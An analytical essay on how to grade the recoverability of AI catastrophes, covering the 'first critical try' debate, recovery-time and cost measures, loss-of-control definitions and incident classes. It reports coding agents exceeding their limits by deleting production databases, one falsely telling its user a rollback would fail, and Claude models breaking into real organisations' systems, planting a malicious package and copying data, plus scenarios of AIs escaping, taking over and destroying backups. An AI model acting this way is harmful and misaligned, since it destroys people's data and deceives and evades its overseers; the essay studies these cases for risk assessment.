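# Measuring How Reversible an AI Catastrophe Would Be

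## What it means to grade how recoverable an AI failure is

An AI failure is an event in which AI systems cause harm or escape control, together with the harm that follows. Some failures are easier to undo than others. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot in an afternoon, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied. People who assess AI risk therefore ask how recoverable a failure would be, as well as how bad and how likely, but they often don't say what they would measure. SCAI's *Question 9*, from the first Singapore Conference on AI in 2023, lists recoverability alongside severity, probability and time sensitivity as matters on which opinions about AI harms differ. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from the developer of ChatGPT, ranks failures from "painful setbacks for humanity to irrecoverable loss of human thriving"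 but doesn't define the boundary between the two.

Where that line falls matters a great deal for policy, because people can let some recoverable AI failures happen and learn from them, but they have to prevent the ones they could not recover from.

### One try or many

The best-known argument that AI allows no recovery comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that MIRI later republished, he wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means giving an AI goals that are safe for people, and the critical try is the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everybody. Science usually advances through failed attempts, but a misaligned system at that level would leave no one alive to try again. Yudkowsky grants that builders learn something from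 weaker systems, but he worries that those lessons have to hold for a far more capable system, under conditions that nobody can test without risking everyone's life.

Yudkowsky's critics expect a run of smaller failures that people can correct, though some accept that there is only one critical try. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agreed that alignment must work on the first critical try but expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and errors before it. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, added that people might catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from that, and that the world might avoid ever putting one AI in a position to succeed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree more with Yudkowsky in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary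 Government Intervention*. They write mainly about people misusing AI and rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. OpenAI describes advanced AI as one point in a series of systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* countered that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it.

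Both positions depend on a measure of recovery that neither side states. Yudkowsky's is whether anyone survives to try again. He applies it so strictly that he writes he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that test, a disaster that killed a billion people and then stopped would be recoverable. The test also combines two conditions, that people are alive and that they can try again. Extinction violates both, but if an AI left everyone alive under its permanent control, the verdict would depend on which condition the assessor used.

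The critics' measure is looser. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Recovery here means that the developer fixed its product and resumed using it, which is a fair measure for a fault inside one company but a poor one for harm to outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who report flaws. They set no threshold, in dollars or years, for saying that society had failed to recover.

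Part of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, which is a separate question from whether it could be reversed. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a water bottle makes a critical try at whether it is poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the risk of an AI takeover at something like 1% to 40% and asked how anyone could be so confident that current safety work is insufficient. Someone could accept that range and still think a takeover would be irreversible.

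### What an assessor has to decide

Anyone who calls a failure recoverable assumes a baseline, which is the state or path they measure recovery against. The baseline may be the world just before the failure, or the world as it would have been without the failure. For example, if an economy growing 3% a year loses 10% of its output and then resumes growing at 3%, it regains its old level after about three and a half years but stays 10% below the path it would have followed.

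Using the world without the failure as the baseline requires forecasting that world, and for AI the forecast can change the grade. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer gains the capability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If someone steals a dangerous model, the world becomes permanently more dangerous than it was the day before the theft. But relative to a world without the theft, the added danger may last only months or a couple of years, because others would have built or released something similar by then.

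Recovery also needs someone to carry it out. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Yudkowsky (2026) observes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that the mission was a one-shot project for a manager or scientist who had staked part of a career on it, but not for humanity. Similarly, he notes that the founders of a shoe start-up get many tries at designing a good shoe but only one at keeping the company alive, so a failure that is minor at one scale can be final at another.

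The grade also depends on which means of repair the assessor assumes will be available. When a reader asked whether global warming was a one-shot problem, Yudkowsky replied that it is hard to reverse but potentially reversible with geoengineering. Whether warming counts as reversible thus depends on whether the assessor allows for a technology that nobody has yet used on that scale. A failure can also destroy the means of repairing it. In November 1982, engineers sent a battery software update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and the engineers never regained contact. An assessor who counts on remote shutdown or backups has to ask whether the AI system could disable them first.

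The horizon is the period over which an assessor counts losses and allows for recovery. A longer horizon leaves time for slow repairs to finish, but also for small continuing risks to add up. An extra 0.1% chance of disaster each year comes to about 1% over ten years and about 63% over a thousand. How long people have to respond depends on the failure itself, not on the horizon the assessor picks. Carlsmith imagines two AI agents that escape in different countries and start to gather power without coordinating. If the escapes come six months apart, people may have recovered full control from the first before the second gets going, but they may not if the escapes come only a few days apart.

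The grade also depends on whether the assessor judges before the event or with hindsight. In Yudkowsky's telling, French commanders before 1940 thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. They treated a breach there as correctable because they expected to have time to rush troops to the gap. The Germans came through fast enough that France fell. (Readers of the essay disputed some of this military history.) Before the event, an assessor can honestly offer at most a range of possible recoveries with a probability for each. Carlsmith notes that a course of action may be objectively safe but still risky on the available evidence, and that people may not know when the critical try is under way. Hindsight is biased because only survivors can look back, so a record of past recoveries will never include a failure that killed everyone,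 however likely such failures were.

### Stopping the harm and repairing it

Containment means stopping a failure from doing further harm. Restoration means repairing the harm already done to return the world to the baseline. Success at one does not imply success at the other. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding AI that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Regaining control of the AI was simple, but recovering the data depends on whether someone kept a copy.

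The scale that Stix and colleagues propose covers only containment. They grade loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control (definitions differ on whether people could regain it), by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the system from taking further harmful actions and to interrupt the process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. They used the same estimate of economic damage for both scores, reasoning that harm that takes longer to stop usually costs more. As a result, their chart can't represent a failure that does little economic damage but can't be stopped, or one that does ruinous damage but ends within a day.

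### Four measures

Recovery time is the time from the failure until people have recovered a stated share of the loss. Recovery cost is the resources used for containment and restoration, including any damage the response causes. The share of earlier options still reachable compares the futures people could have brought about before the failure with those they still can, taking into account how likely they are to succeed and how long it would take. Permanent loss of future value is how much of the future's total value the failure permanently removes, by whatever standard of value the assessor states. On most definitions, an existential catastrophe removes most of it.

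Recoverability is a matter of degree in each of these. To call a failure effectively irreversible, an assessor has to set a threshold past which it counts as permanent, even though recovery may still be physically possible.

### Five test cases

Five invented cases, which are not forecasts, let us compare the measures on the same facts. Their numbers stay the same throughout and, unlike real estimates, are round and certain.

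| Case | What happens | World output | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUTAGE | AI agents disable power and payments | Falls 10% | Output climbs back in a straight line over one year; repairs cost $1 trillion |
| LEAK | Copies of a dangerous model spread beyond recall | Unchanged | Each later year carries an extra 0.1% chance of an event like PANDEMIC |
| PANDEMIC | A pathogen made with the help of AI kills 10% of people | Falls 10% | The gap in output shrinks by 2% of itself a year |
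| REGIME | An AI-run police state rules the world | Unchanged | Each year brings a 1% chance of overthrow and a 0.25% chance of extinction |
| EXTINCTION | No one survives | Ends | Nobody remains to respond |

Gaps in output are relative to the path output would have taken without the failure. In OUTAGE, output is 5% below that path after six months and back on it after twelve. In PANDEMIC, the gap is 9.8% after one year and about 9.6% after two, and it never fully closes. The extra risk in LEAK adds to the existing risk of pandemics and lasts indefinitely. This assumes that rival developers would not soon have created the same danger anyway. In REGIME, the two yearly chances apply for as long as the regime stands.

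OUTAGE, PANDEMIC and EXTINCTION closely resemble scenarios in the literature. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in disruption of critical infrastructure and two in engineered pandemics. They excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so nothing like REGIME appears on their chart. REGIME belongs among the test cases because it separates the two conditions in Yudkowsky's argument. People are alive, but they are not free to try again while the regime lasts.

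LEAK and PANDEMIC show the difference between containment and restoration. In LEAK, nobody can recall the copies, but on the first day there is no damage to repair. In PANDEMIC, nothing is left to contain once the outbreak has ended, but the economy recovers slowly and the deaths are permanent.

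## Recovery time

To measure recovery time, an assessor must first pick a completion threshold, the share of the loss that people must make good before recovery counts as complete. In OUTAGE the choice hardly matters, because half the loss is made good in six months, 90% in about eleven and all of it in a year. In PANDEMIC, where the gap in output closes at 2% a year, half of it closes in about 35 years, 90% in about 115 and 99% in about 230, but it never closes completely. Depending on the threshold, an assessor could truthfully report that the world mostly recovers within a lifetime or that it never fully recovers.

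Many recoveries slow down as they near the baseline, so with a threshold of 100%, an assessor would grade a loss as permanent even if the remaining gap were too small for anyone to notice. A lower threshold avoids this, but stating it as a share of the loss hides how much is still missing. In PANDEMIC, 90% of the gap has closed after 115 years, and output is then 1% below its path. If a worse pandemic cut output by 80% and the gap shrank at the same rate, 90% of it would also have closed after 115 years, but output would still be 8% below its path and would take about 220 years in total to come within 1%. A fixed distance from the baseline is the better threshold for comparing failures of different sizes.

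The assessor also has to decide which loss to time. The deaths in PANDEMIC are permanent, whatever the recovery threshold. LEAK and REGIME leave output unchanged, so an assessor who tracks only output would find nothing to time. People in REGIME lose control over their own future, and when they regain it depends on chance. With a 1% chance of overthrow and a 0.25% chance of extinction each year, the probability that the regime has been overthrown reaches 50% after about 78 years. It never rises above 80%, because extinction comes first in one case out of five. The average recovery time is therefore infinite, so the median is more useful here, as long as the assessor also gives the chance that recovery never comes.

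### The area under the loss curve

Recovery time ignores how deep the loss is along the way. Earthquake engineers deal with this by measuring an area. Michel Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure over time, with 100% meaning undamaged. Quality drops when the earthquake strikes and climbs as people make repairs. The loss of resilience, R, is the area between that curve and the 100% line:

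R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, taken from t₀ to t₁

Here Q(t) is the quality at time t, t₀ is when the earthquake strikes and t₁ is when repairs are complete. If quality drops instantly and recovers at a steady pace, the area is a triangle, which engineers call the resilience triangle.

For output, the OUTAGE loss is a triangle 10% high and one year wide, so its area is 5% of one year's output. The PANDEMIC loss is a long curve whose area is the initial gap divided by the rate at which the gap closes. That is 10% divided by 2% a year, or five years' output, which is a hundred times the area for OUTAGE. This counts distant losses the same as present ones, and discounting would shrink the total. PANDEMIC's area is finite, even though output never fully recovers, only because the gap keeps shrinking. If output settled permanently at 1% below its path, the area would keep growing for as long as the assessor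 kept counting.

The area can also be the same for very different failures. A standstill of the world economy for 18 days, followed by instant recovery, has the same area as OUTAGE. Most people could get through a year of shortages that start at 10% and ease off, but far fewer could get through 18 days without power, food deliveries or working hospitals. An assessor who uses the area should therefore also report the lowest point.

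### Deleted databases

Some of the AI failures with the best-documented timelines involve coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. In three prominent cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted a live database, and the owner at first believed the data was gone but later recovered it.

The first, Jason Lemkin, was an entrepreneur trying out an agent from the software company Replit in July 2025. The agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier version, would not work. LatestLY (2025) reproduced a post in which Lemkin wrote that Replit had been wrong and the rollback had worked. This is probably the wiped database that Stix and colleagues mention.

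The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, published an hour-by-hour timeline of the second case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. At about 11 p.m. on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code ran a command that destroyed the systems behind Grigorev's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automatic backups disappeared too. About 90 minutes later, the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account. By about 10 p.m. the next day he had everything back, including a table of 1,943,200 answers. Fortune (2026) also reported the recovery. But on 7 March, more than a week after the recovery, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, still described the data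 as lost.

The third case shows that a single failure can have several recovery times. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives 24 April 2026 as the date when an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds. According to PC Gamer, the founder, Jer Crane, spent two days trying to reconstruct the data from a three-month-old backup and recent transaction statements. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups. After Railway's chief executive heard about the case, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, dates the restoration to Sunday, 26 April, and describes 30 hours of chaos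 at PocketOS.

The repair took half an hour once the right person knew, but recovery time in the sense used here is measured from the deletion, and was about two days. If Crane's old backup had been enough to get customers working again, a low completion threshold would have given a shorter recovery time. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) recorded "significant data loss", but *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab of Railway, reports that the customer ended up with all its data. Counts of permanent losses based on entries written in the first days after an incident will probably be too high.

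In each case a usable copy existed the whole time, but the owner either was told that it didn't or could not see it, so part of the recovery time was spent finding out what could be recovered. Grigorev now has a program restore the backup every night and check that the result works. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but the agent had sent its command directly to Railway's servers, where deletion took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour window to those commands too, which gives people more time before a deletion becomes final but does not speed up the repair.

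### Recovery time relative to the speed of the failure

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has defined irreversibility without using a fixed number of years. Under its definition, a changed state is irreversible on a given timescale if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than the change itself took. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible in this sense if the ice melts over centuries and would need many thousands of years to regrow. The definition suits ice sheets because they change slowly and nobody knows how to rebuild one.

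The IPCC's comparison of recovery time with the time the damage took works badly for fast AI failures. PocketOS needed roughly 20,000 times as long to recover its database as the agent had needed to delete it, so the deletion counts as irreversible, even though the company lost nothing permanently. OUTAGE would also count as irreversible if the agents disabled the power grid in an afternoon. A slow failure could wrongly count as reversible. If people handed their important decisions to AI systems over a century and took another century to regain control of them, the two periods would match, but several generations would have lived and died without that control.

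Read literally, the condition about natural processes also makes every database deletion irreversible, however good the backups are, because no natural process restores a deleted database. An assessor could drop that condition and allow for deliberate repair, but the ratio would still depend as much on how fast the damage happened as on how hard it was to undo.

The ratio is still useful for planning. When a failure takes nine seconds, nobody can step in partway through, so recovery depends almost entirely on what people prepared beforehand. To grade the harm, it makes more sense to compare recovery time with how long the people affected can manage without what they lost. For example, a car rental firm needs its reservations back the same morning, while a student can usually hand in homework a day late.

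### Break-ins that nobody noticed

The owners of the three databases knew within hours that something was wrong. Other failures go unnoticed for months, and all of that delay counts towards recovery time, which is measured from the failure itself. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then went back through its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had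 left them connected.

The earliest of these break-ins dated from April. Anthropic sent notifications on 27 July, and the two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Three days later it was still helping them with repairs and trying to contact the third. In September Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. The company found it in August, about seven months after it happened, and then scanned about 481 million records without finding anything else as serious.

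In these cases the harm stopped long before anyone knew about it. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the intrusion ended when the run did. The clearest example of active containment came from outside Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code, and PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. By then 15 outside systems had run it. One of them, a scanner at a security company, leaked login details that the model used to get into the company's database. The company would still have to replace those details after the package was removed. In another incident Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data in bulk and deleted records. The owner could restore the deleted records from a backup, if there was one, but could not make the copied data private again.

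Luck also affected how soon the harm stopped. One model ended its attack on its own after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic's researchers re-ran that model from points in the record of that run, it kept attacking in most of the re-runs. The original stopping time was therefore a rather lucky result from a wide range of possible ones.

Better monitoring could shorten the delay before discovery, though not in every case. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But another set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the whole environment as simulated.

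### How many agent actions cannot be undone

Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. For ordinary use, the main estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through the company's public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. Claude judged each call from its context, and 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. The example given was an email to a customer.

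Anthropic acknowledges that the sample covers only one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and that nearly half of it is software engineering. Tasks with more steps also count more heavily. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could. They also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, such as a trade that an agent orders in a test but nobody executes.

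A more basic difficulty is that they had to judge each action in isolation, and a small share of irreversible actions can affect a large share of tasks. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with a hundred actions would include at least one irreversible action. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the share of tasks lower, but the 0.8% figure alone isn't enough to work out how much lower.

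Whether someone can undo an action also depends on facts outside it. The command that deleted PocketOS's database had no undo function, so a reviewer who saw only the command would have had good reason to call it irreversible. The data came back because Railway kept copies elsewhere. At a company without such copies, the same command would have permanently destroyed the data. Irreversible actions can also be harmless, as most emails to customers are. The 0.8% is therefore best read as a rough measure of how many actions deserve a second look beforehand, not of how often agents cause permanent harm.

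### From small failures to large ones

Three recovered databases out of three is weak evidence even about databases. If 63% of such deletions were permanent, there would still be about a 5% chance of three recoveries in three cases, so even a random sample of this size could not rule out that rate at the 95% confidence level. These cases were also not chosen at random. Crane's post about PocketOS drew more than 6.8 million views, and the head of Railway stepped in personally. A customer without an audience might have waited longer or given up.

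The bigger problem is that these repairs relied on people and systems that the failure had not affected. AWS and Railway were working normally when their customers' data disappeared, and they had copies that the agents had not destroyed. Railway keeps its emergency backups at a separate site in case it loses a data centre, but a catastrophe that reached every site would leave no provider able to help. In OUTAGE, the engineers who would have to restore the power grid would themselves be without power and payments, and in EXTINCTION nobody would be alive to start a recovery.

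The agents in these incidents also did nothing to prevent the repair. Replit's agent gave Lemkin false information about the rollback, but he could discover this by trying the rollback. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. An AI system that was trying to stay in control would have strong reason to destroy the backups first and to keep people from noticing. No incident described here shows how long recovery would take against such a system.

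Small incidents give realistic times for ordinary steps, such as noticing that something is wrong or finding out which copies survive. In a large failure, those steps would probably take longer than recorded, because thousands of organisations would be attempting them at once and competing for the same specialists.

### Recovery after a collapse of civilization

For the largest failures, writers have used history and thought experiments about survivors rebuilding after a collapse. They disagree on what the survivors would have to rebuild. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, found "recovery" used to mean regaining industry, regaining technology like today's, or regaining a space programme that could settle other worlds. Some works switch between meanings. Luisa Rodriguez's post on the path to recovery, for example, uses the term for regaining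 current levels of technology in its summary, but for regaining industry in its detailed discussion.

Each of these thresholds could mark the completion of recovery, but a civilization could pass one centuries before the next, or never reach the next. Arepo points out that getting from industry to lasting settlement in space may be much harder or easier than regaining industry, and that a rebuilt civilization might collapse again, perhaps many times. If recovery means regaining industry, a society that industrialised and then fell apart a century later would still count as having recovered. It is also hard to tell when a society has passed the middle threshold. Lewis Dartnell, in *The Knowledge*, imagines a rebuilt society that uses traditional windmills and waterwheels to feed electricity into local grids, and there may be no clear date on which such a mixture matches today's technology.

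Published estimates of recovery time are scarce. Arepo quotes a figure from William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which says that most of the rest of the world industrialised less than two hundred years after Britain had. MacAskill takes this as a sign that farming societies can generally industrialise quickly once the knowledge exists. The figure is reasonable evidence of how fast industry can spread, but it is not an estimate of recovery time after a collapse. It comes from a single historical episode, in which the later countries could buy machines from a working industrial economy and hire people who knew how to run them. Survivors of a global collapse might have only books and ruins. The two hundred years also start from Britain's success, so they leave out the time survivors would need to re-establish farming and build the first factories. Nick Bostrom has also warned that survivors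 might find the most easily mined coal, oil and minerals already gone.

An AI catastrophe could add a delay with no parallel in that history. If the systems that caused the collapse were still running, survivors would have to contain them before they could safely rebuild anything those systems could use or attack. Some AI catastrophes, such as PANDEMIC and REGIME, leave industry and technology in place, so the recovery time is zero by any of these technological thresholds, even with a tenth of humanity dead or everyone living under a police state.

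Recovery time hardly matters to people whose main concern is whether humanity eventually settles space. Arepo, following a calculation by Bostrom, treats a delay of ten million years as a small loss compared with the risk of going extinct before settling space.

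## Recovery cost

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

The new wording changes which failures qualify. If people could stop a runaway system only by cutting off electricity across a continent, they would have a clear path to regaining control, but a ruinous one, so the case fits the 2026 wording better than the 2025 wording. A failure with an easy remedy that nobody knows about fits the 2025 wording better. For two days, the founder of PocketOS saw no clear path to recovering the deleted data, although the repair took half an hour.

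Neither wording sets a threshold for the cost or specifies who would bear it. Both also cover only the cost of containing the AI system, not of repairing the damage. If a system wrecked a country's banks in an afternoon and its operators then easily switched it off, the cost of regaining control would be low, even if rebuilding the banks took a decade. The condition that the system be outside anyone's control also excludes many cases. A dictator who commanded the police AI in REGIME would be in control of it, and each copy in LEAK has a user. Of the five test cases, only OUTAGE and EXTINCTION are likely to qualify, and only if the AI systems were acting on their own.

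### Other definitions of loss of control

Stix and colleagues compared published definitions of loss of control and found no agreement on whether people could regain it. Gladstone AI's action plan for the US State Department describes a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about recovery. Read broadly, the code's definition already covers ordinary mishaps. Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought a dozen eggs for $31 when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

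Authors also disagree about how capable an AI has to be for the term "loss of control" to apply. Some mean superintelligence, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Definitions from other industries offer little help because they cover very different things. In car safety, the term can mean a skid, which a driver may correct within a second.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts with the more basic question of what it means to be in control, and treats coordinated groups and humanity as separate cases. This distinction matters for recovery cost because a company might be unable to stop its own system even if it spent all it could, while a government could still order the data centres to shut down.

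### Grading incidents by what people have to shut down

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for responding to catastrophic incidents, starts by distinguishing incidents where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". Governments need a response plan for the first kind, but for the second such a plan is no use, and the only sensible spending is on prevention. The second kind includes futures in which people survive but remain powerless indefinitely, as well as extinction.

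Gruetzemacher then sorts incidents into three classes, according to how much infrastructure their severity would justify shutting down:

| Class | Response that the incident justifies |
|---|---|
| 0 | Targeted measures that disrupt at most a single data centre |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on data centres, networks or robots |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity and production |

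The classes are meant to differ by roughly a factor of ten in the severity of the response, though Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries are unclear. A Class 2 response would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care.

This approach has two advantages over an estimate in dollars. Officials can tell what they would have to switch off well before anyone can estimate the cost, and the grade includes damage done by the response, which may exceed the damage done by the AI. Gruetzemacher proposes that a class of response becomes justified once the damage to society is about as great as the damage the response would cause. That rule works only if "damage" includes harm still to come, because a shutdown can't prevent harm that has already happened. An incident that has cost $1 billion and is about to cost $10 trillion justifies a far more drastic response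 than one that has cost $10 trillion and is nearly over.

Class 0 doesn't fit the framework well. It includes incidents that a developer could easily stop without outside help, yet Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition, which requires regaining control to be extremely costly. The class makes more sense as a reminder that damage can be expensive to repair even when the incident is cheaply contained. In one of the framework's examples, a rogue agent spreads malware that exploits many previously unknown software flaws. The developer shuts the agent down at almost no cost, but owners of infected computers around the world still have to clean them up.

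Whether recovery is costly or impossible can also change over time. Gruetzemacher suggests that all large power plants keep a human-controlled physical shutdown that hackers can't bypass. If a country installed these, an incident that would have been impossible to stop a year earlier might become possible to stop, though very expensive. An assessor therefore has to grade an incident against the preparations in place on a stated date.

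### Putting prices on twelve scenarios

Stix and colleagues tried to put a figure on the cost, which the definitions do not give. They searched 130 works for scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome, and kept the 40 that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these had an outcome specific enough to price. For six, they found an existing estimate for a similar event, and for the other six they made their own rough calculations.

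| Scenario | Basis of the price | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals from financial systems | "Billions" in the original story | $3 billion | 64 |
| Email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among US adults | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| Blackouts in the US and EU | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
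| US–China conflict | 1–10% of world output | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Security AI locks staff out of US infrastructure | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Estimates of what COVID-19 cost | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Shutdown of an automated economy | Fall in output in the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of people | $50,000 per life | $120 trillion | 96 |
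| Extinction (four scenarios) | Average of a price per life and the world's total wealth | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The scores follow from the formula that Stix and colleagues used to place each scenario on their chart:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, just above their price for extinction, scores 100. Doubling the loss adds about 2 points anywhere on the scale (100 × log₁₀(2) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)), and multiplying it by ten adds about 7.

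A logarithmic scale is a reasonable way to fit a theft and the end of humanity on the same chart, but the scores are easy to misread. The pandemic that kills 25–35% of people scores only 29 points more than the email assistant but costs about 19,000 times as much. The number of points added when the cost doubles also depends on where the scale begins. If Stix and colleagues had put zero at $1 billion instead of $1, each doubling would add about 5 points instead of about 2. Someone who reads the scores as percentages, or averages them across scenarios, will badly understate the worst cases.

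Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their prices are rough. The automated economy scenario involves decades of dislocation, but they priced it using three years of the Great Depression, and they call the result extremely conservative. Their note on the formula lists the cheapest scenario at $30 billion and their detailed list has it at $3 billion, though even a tenfold discrepancy hardly moves a point on the chart at this scale.

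### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues derive three degrees of loss of control from the chart. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues set it by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in a 2011 assessment to classify cyberattacks on data as national-level events. The department chose that threshold to identify serious events, whether or not they were hard to stop, so a $2 billion failure that someone could end by flipping a switch would fall in the Bounded range.

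All 12 scenarios lie above the line. Stix and colleagues take this as evidence that "loss of control" should not cover smaller events, such as the egg purchase or the deleted databases. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they drew the scenarios from works about the future dangers of AI, and people who write about those dangers have little reason to describe a $500,000 accident in detail.

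The highest cost in the Bounded range is also nearly 400,000 times the lowest. The range includes both the $3 billion theft and a pandemic that kills at least two billion people, and the label implies that the world would recover from both. An assessor would need to divide the range much more finely to judge whether a society could recover.

### One estimate for two axes

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so each of the 12 scenarios has the same score on both axes. The scenarios therefore all lie on a single diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information.

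Their defence is partly practical, since the original stories seldom give enough detail to work out how hard the harm would be to stop. They also cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises cost more than shorter ones, and argue that severity and persistence are nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. They invite other researchers to find a better method.

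The evidence shows only that longer events cost more than shorter events of the same kind. A three-day blackout costs more than a three-hour one, but a war's higher cost doesn't show that it is harder to stop than a computer virus. In the original story about the email assistant, years pass before anyone notices what the product is doing to people, which makes it one of the more persistent failures on the list. Yet it has the second-lowest persistence score, because treating anxiety disorders costs little compared with a war. The $6.3 billion cost also covers only one year. Over ten years the cost would be $63 billion and the score 73, so the cost depends on an assumption about duration, which is close to what the persistence axis was meant to measure.

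The chart's dollar figures also measure damage, which can be very different from the cost of recovery. Blackouts might cost households and businesses $2.26 trillion even if engineers could restore the grid for a small fraction of that. In LEAK, the damage on the first day is zero, so the formula is undefined. Persistence also leaves out the cost of repair, so a better version would keep the severity axis and replace persistence with two estimates, one for containment and one for restoration.

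### Recoverability grades in computer security

Computer security teams have graded recovery for years without putting a price on it. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, in the 2012 revision from the US standards agency, has four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Regular | The team can predict the recovery time with the resources it has |
| Supplemented | It can predict the time if it gets additional resources |
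| Extended | It can't predict the time, and it needs additional resources and outside help |
| Not Recoverable | Recovery is impossible, for example because someone has published stolen data |

NIST followed this with a third revision, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, in April 2025.

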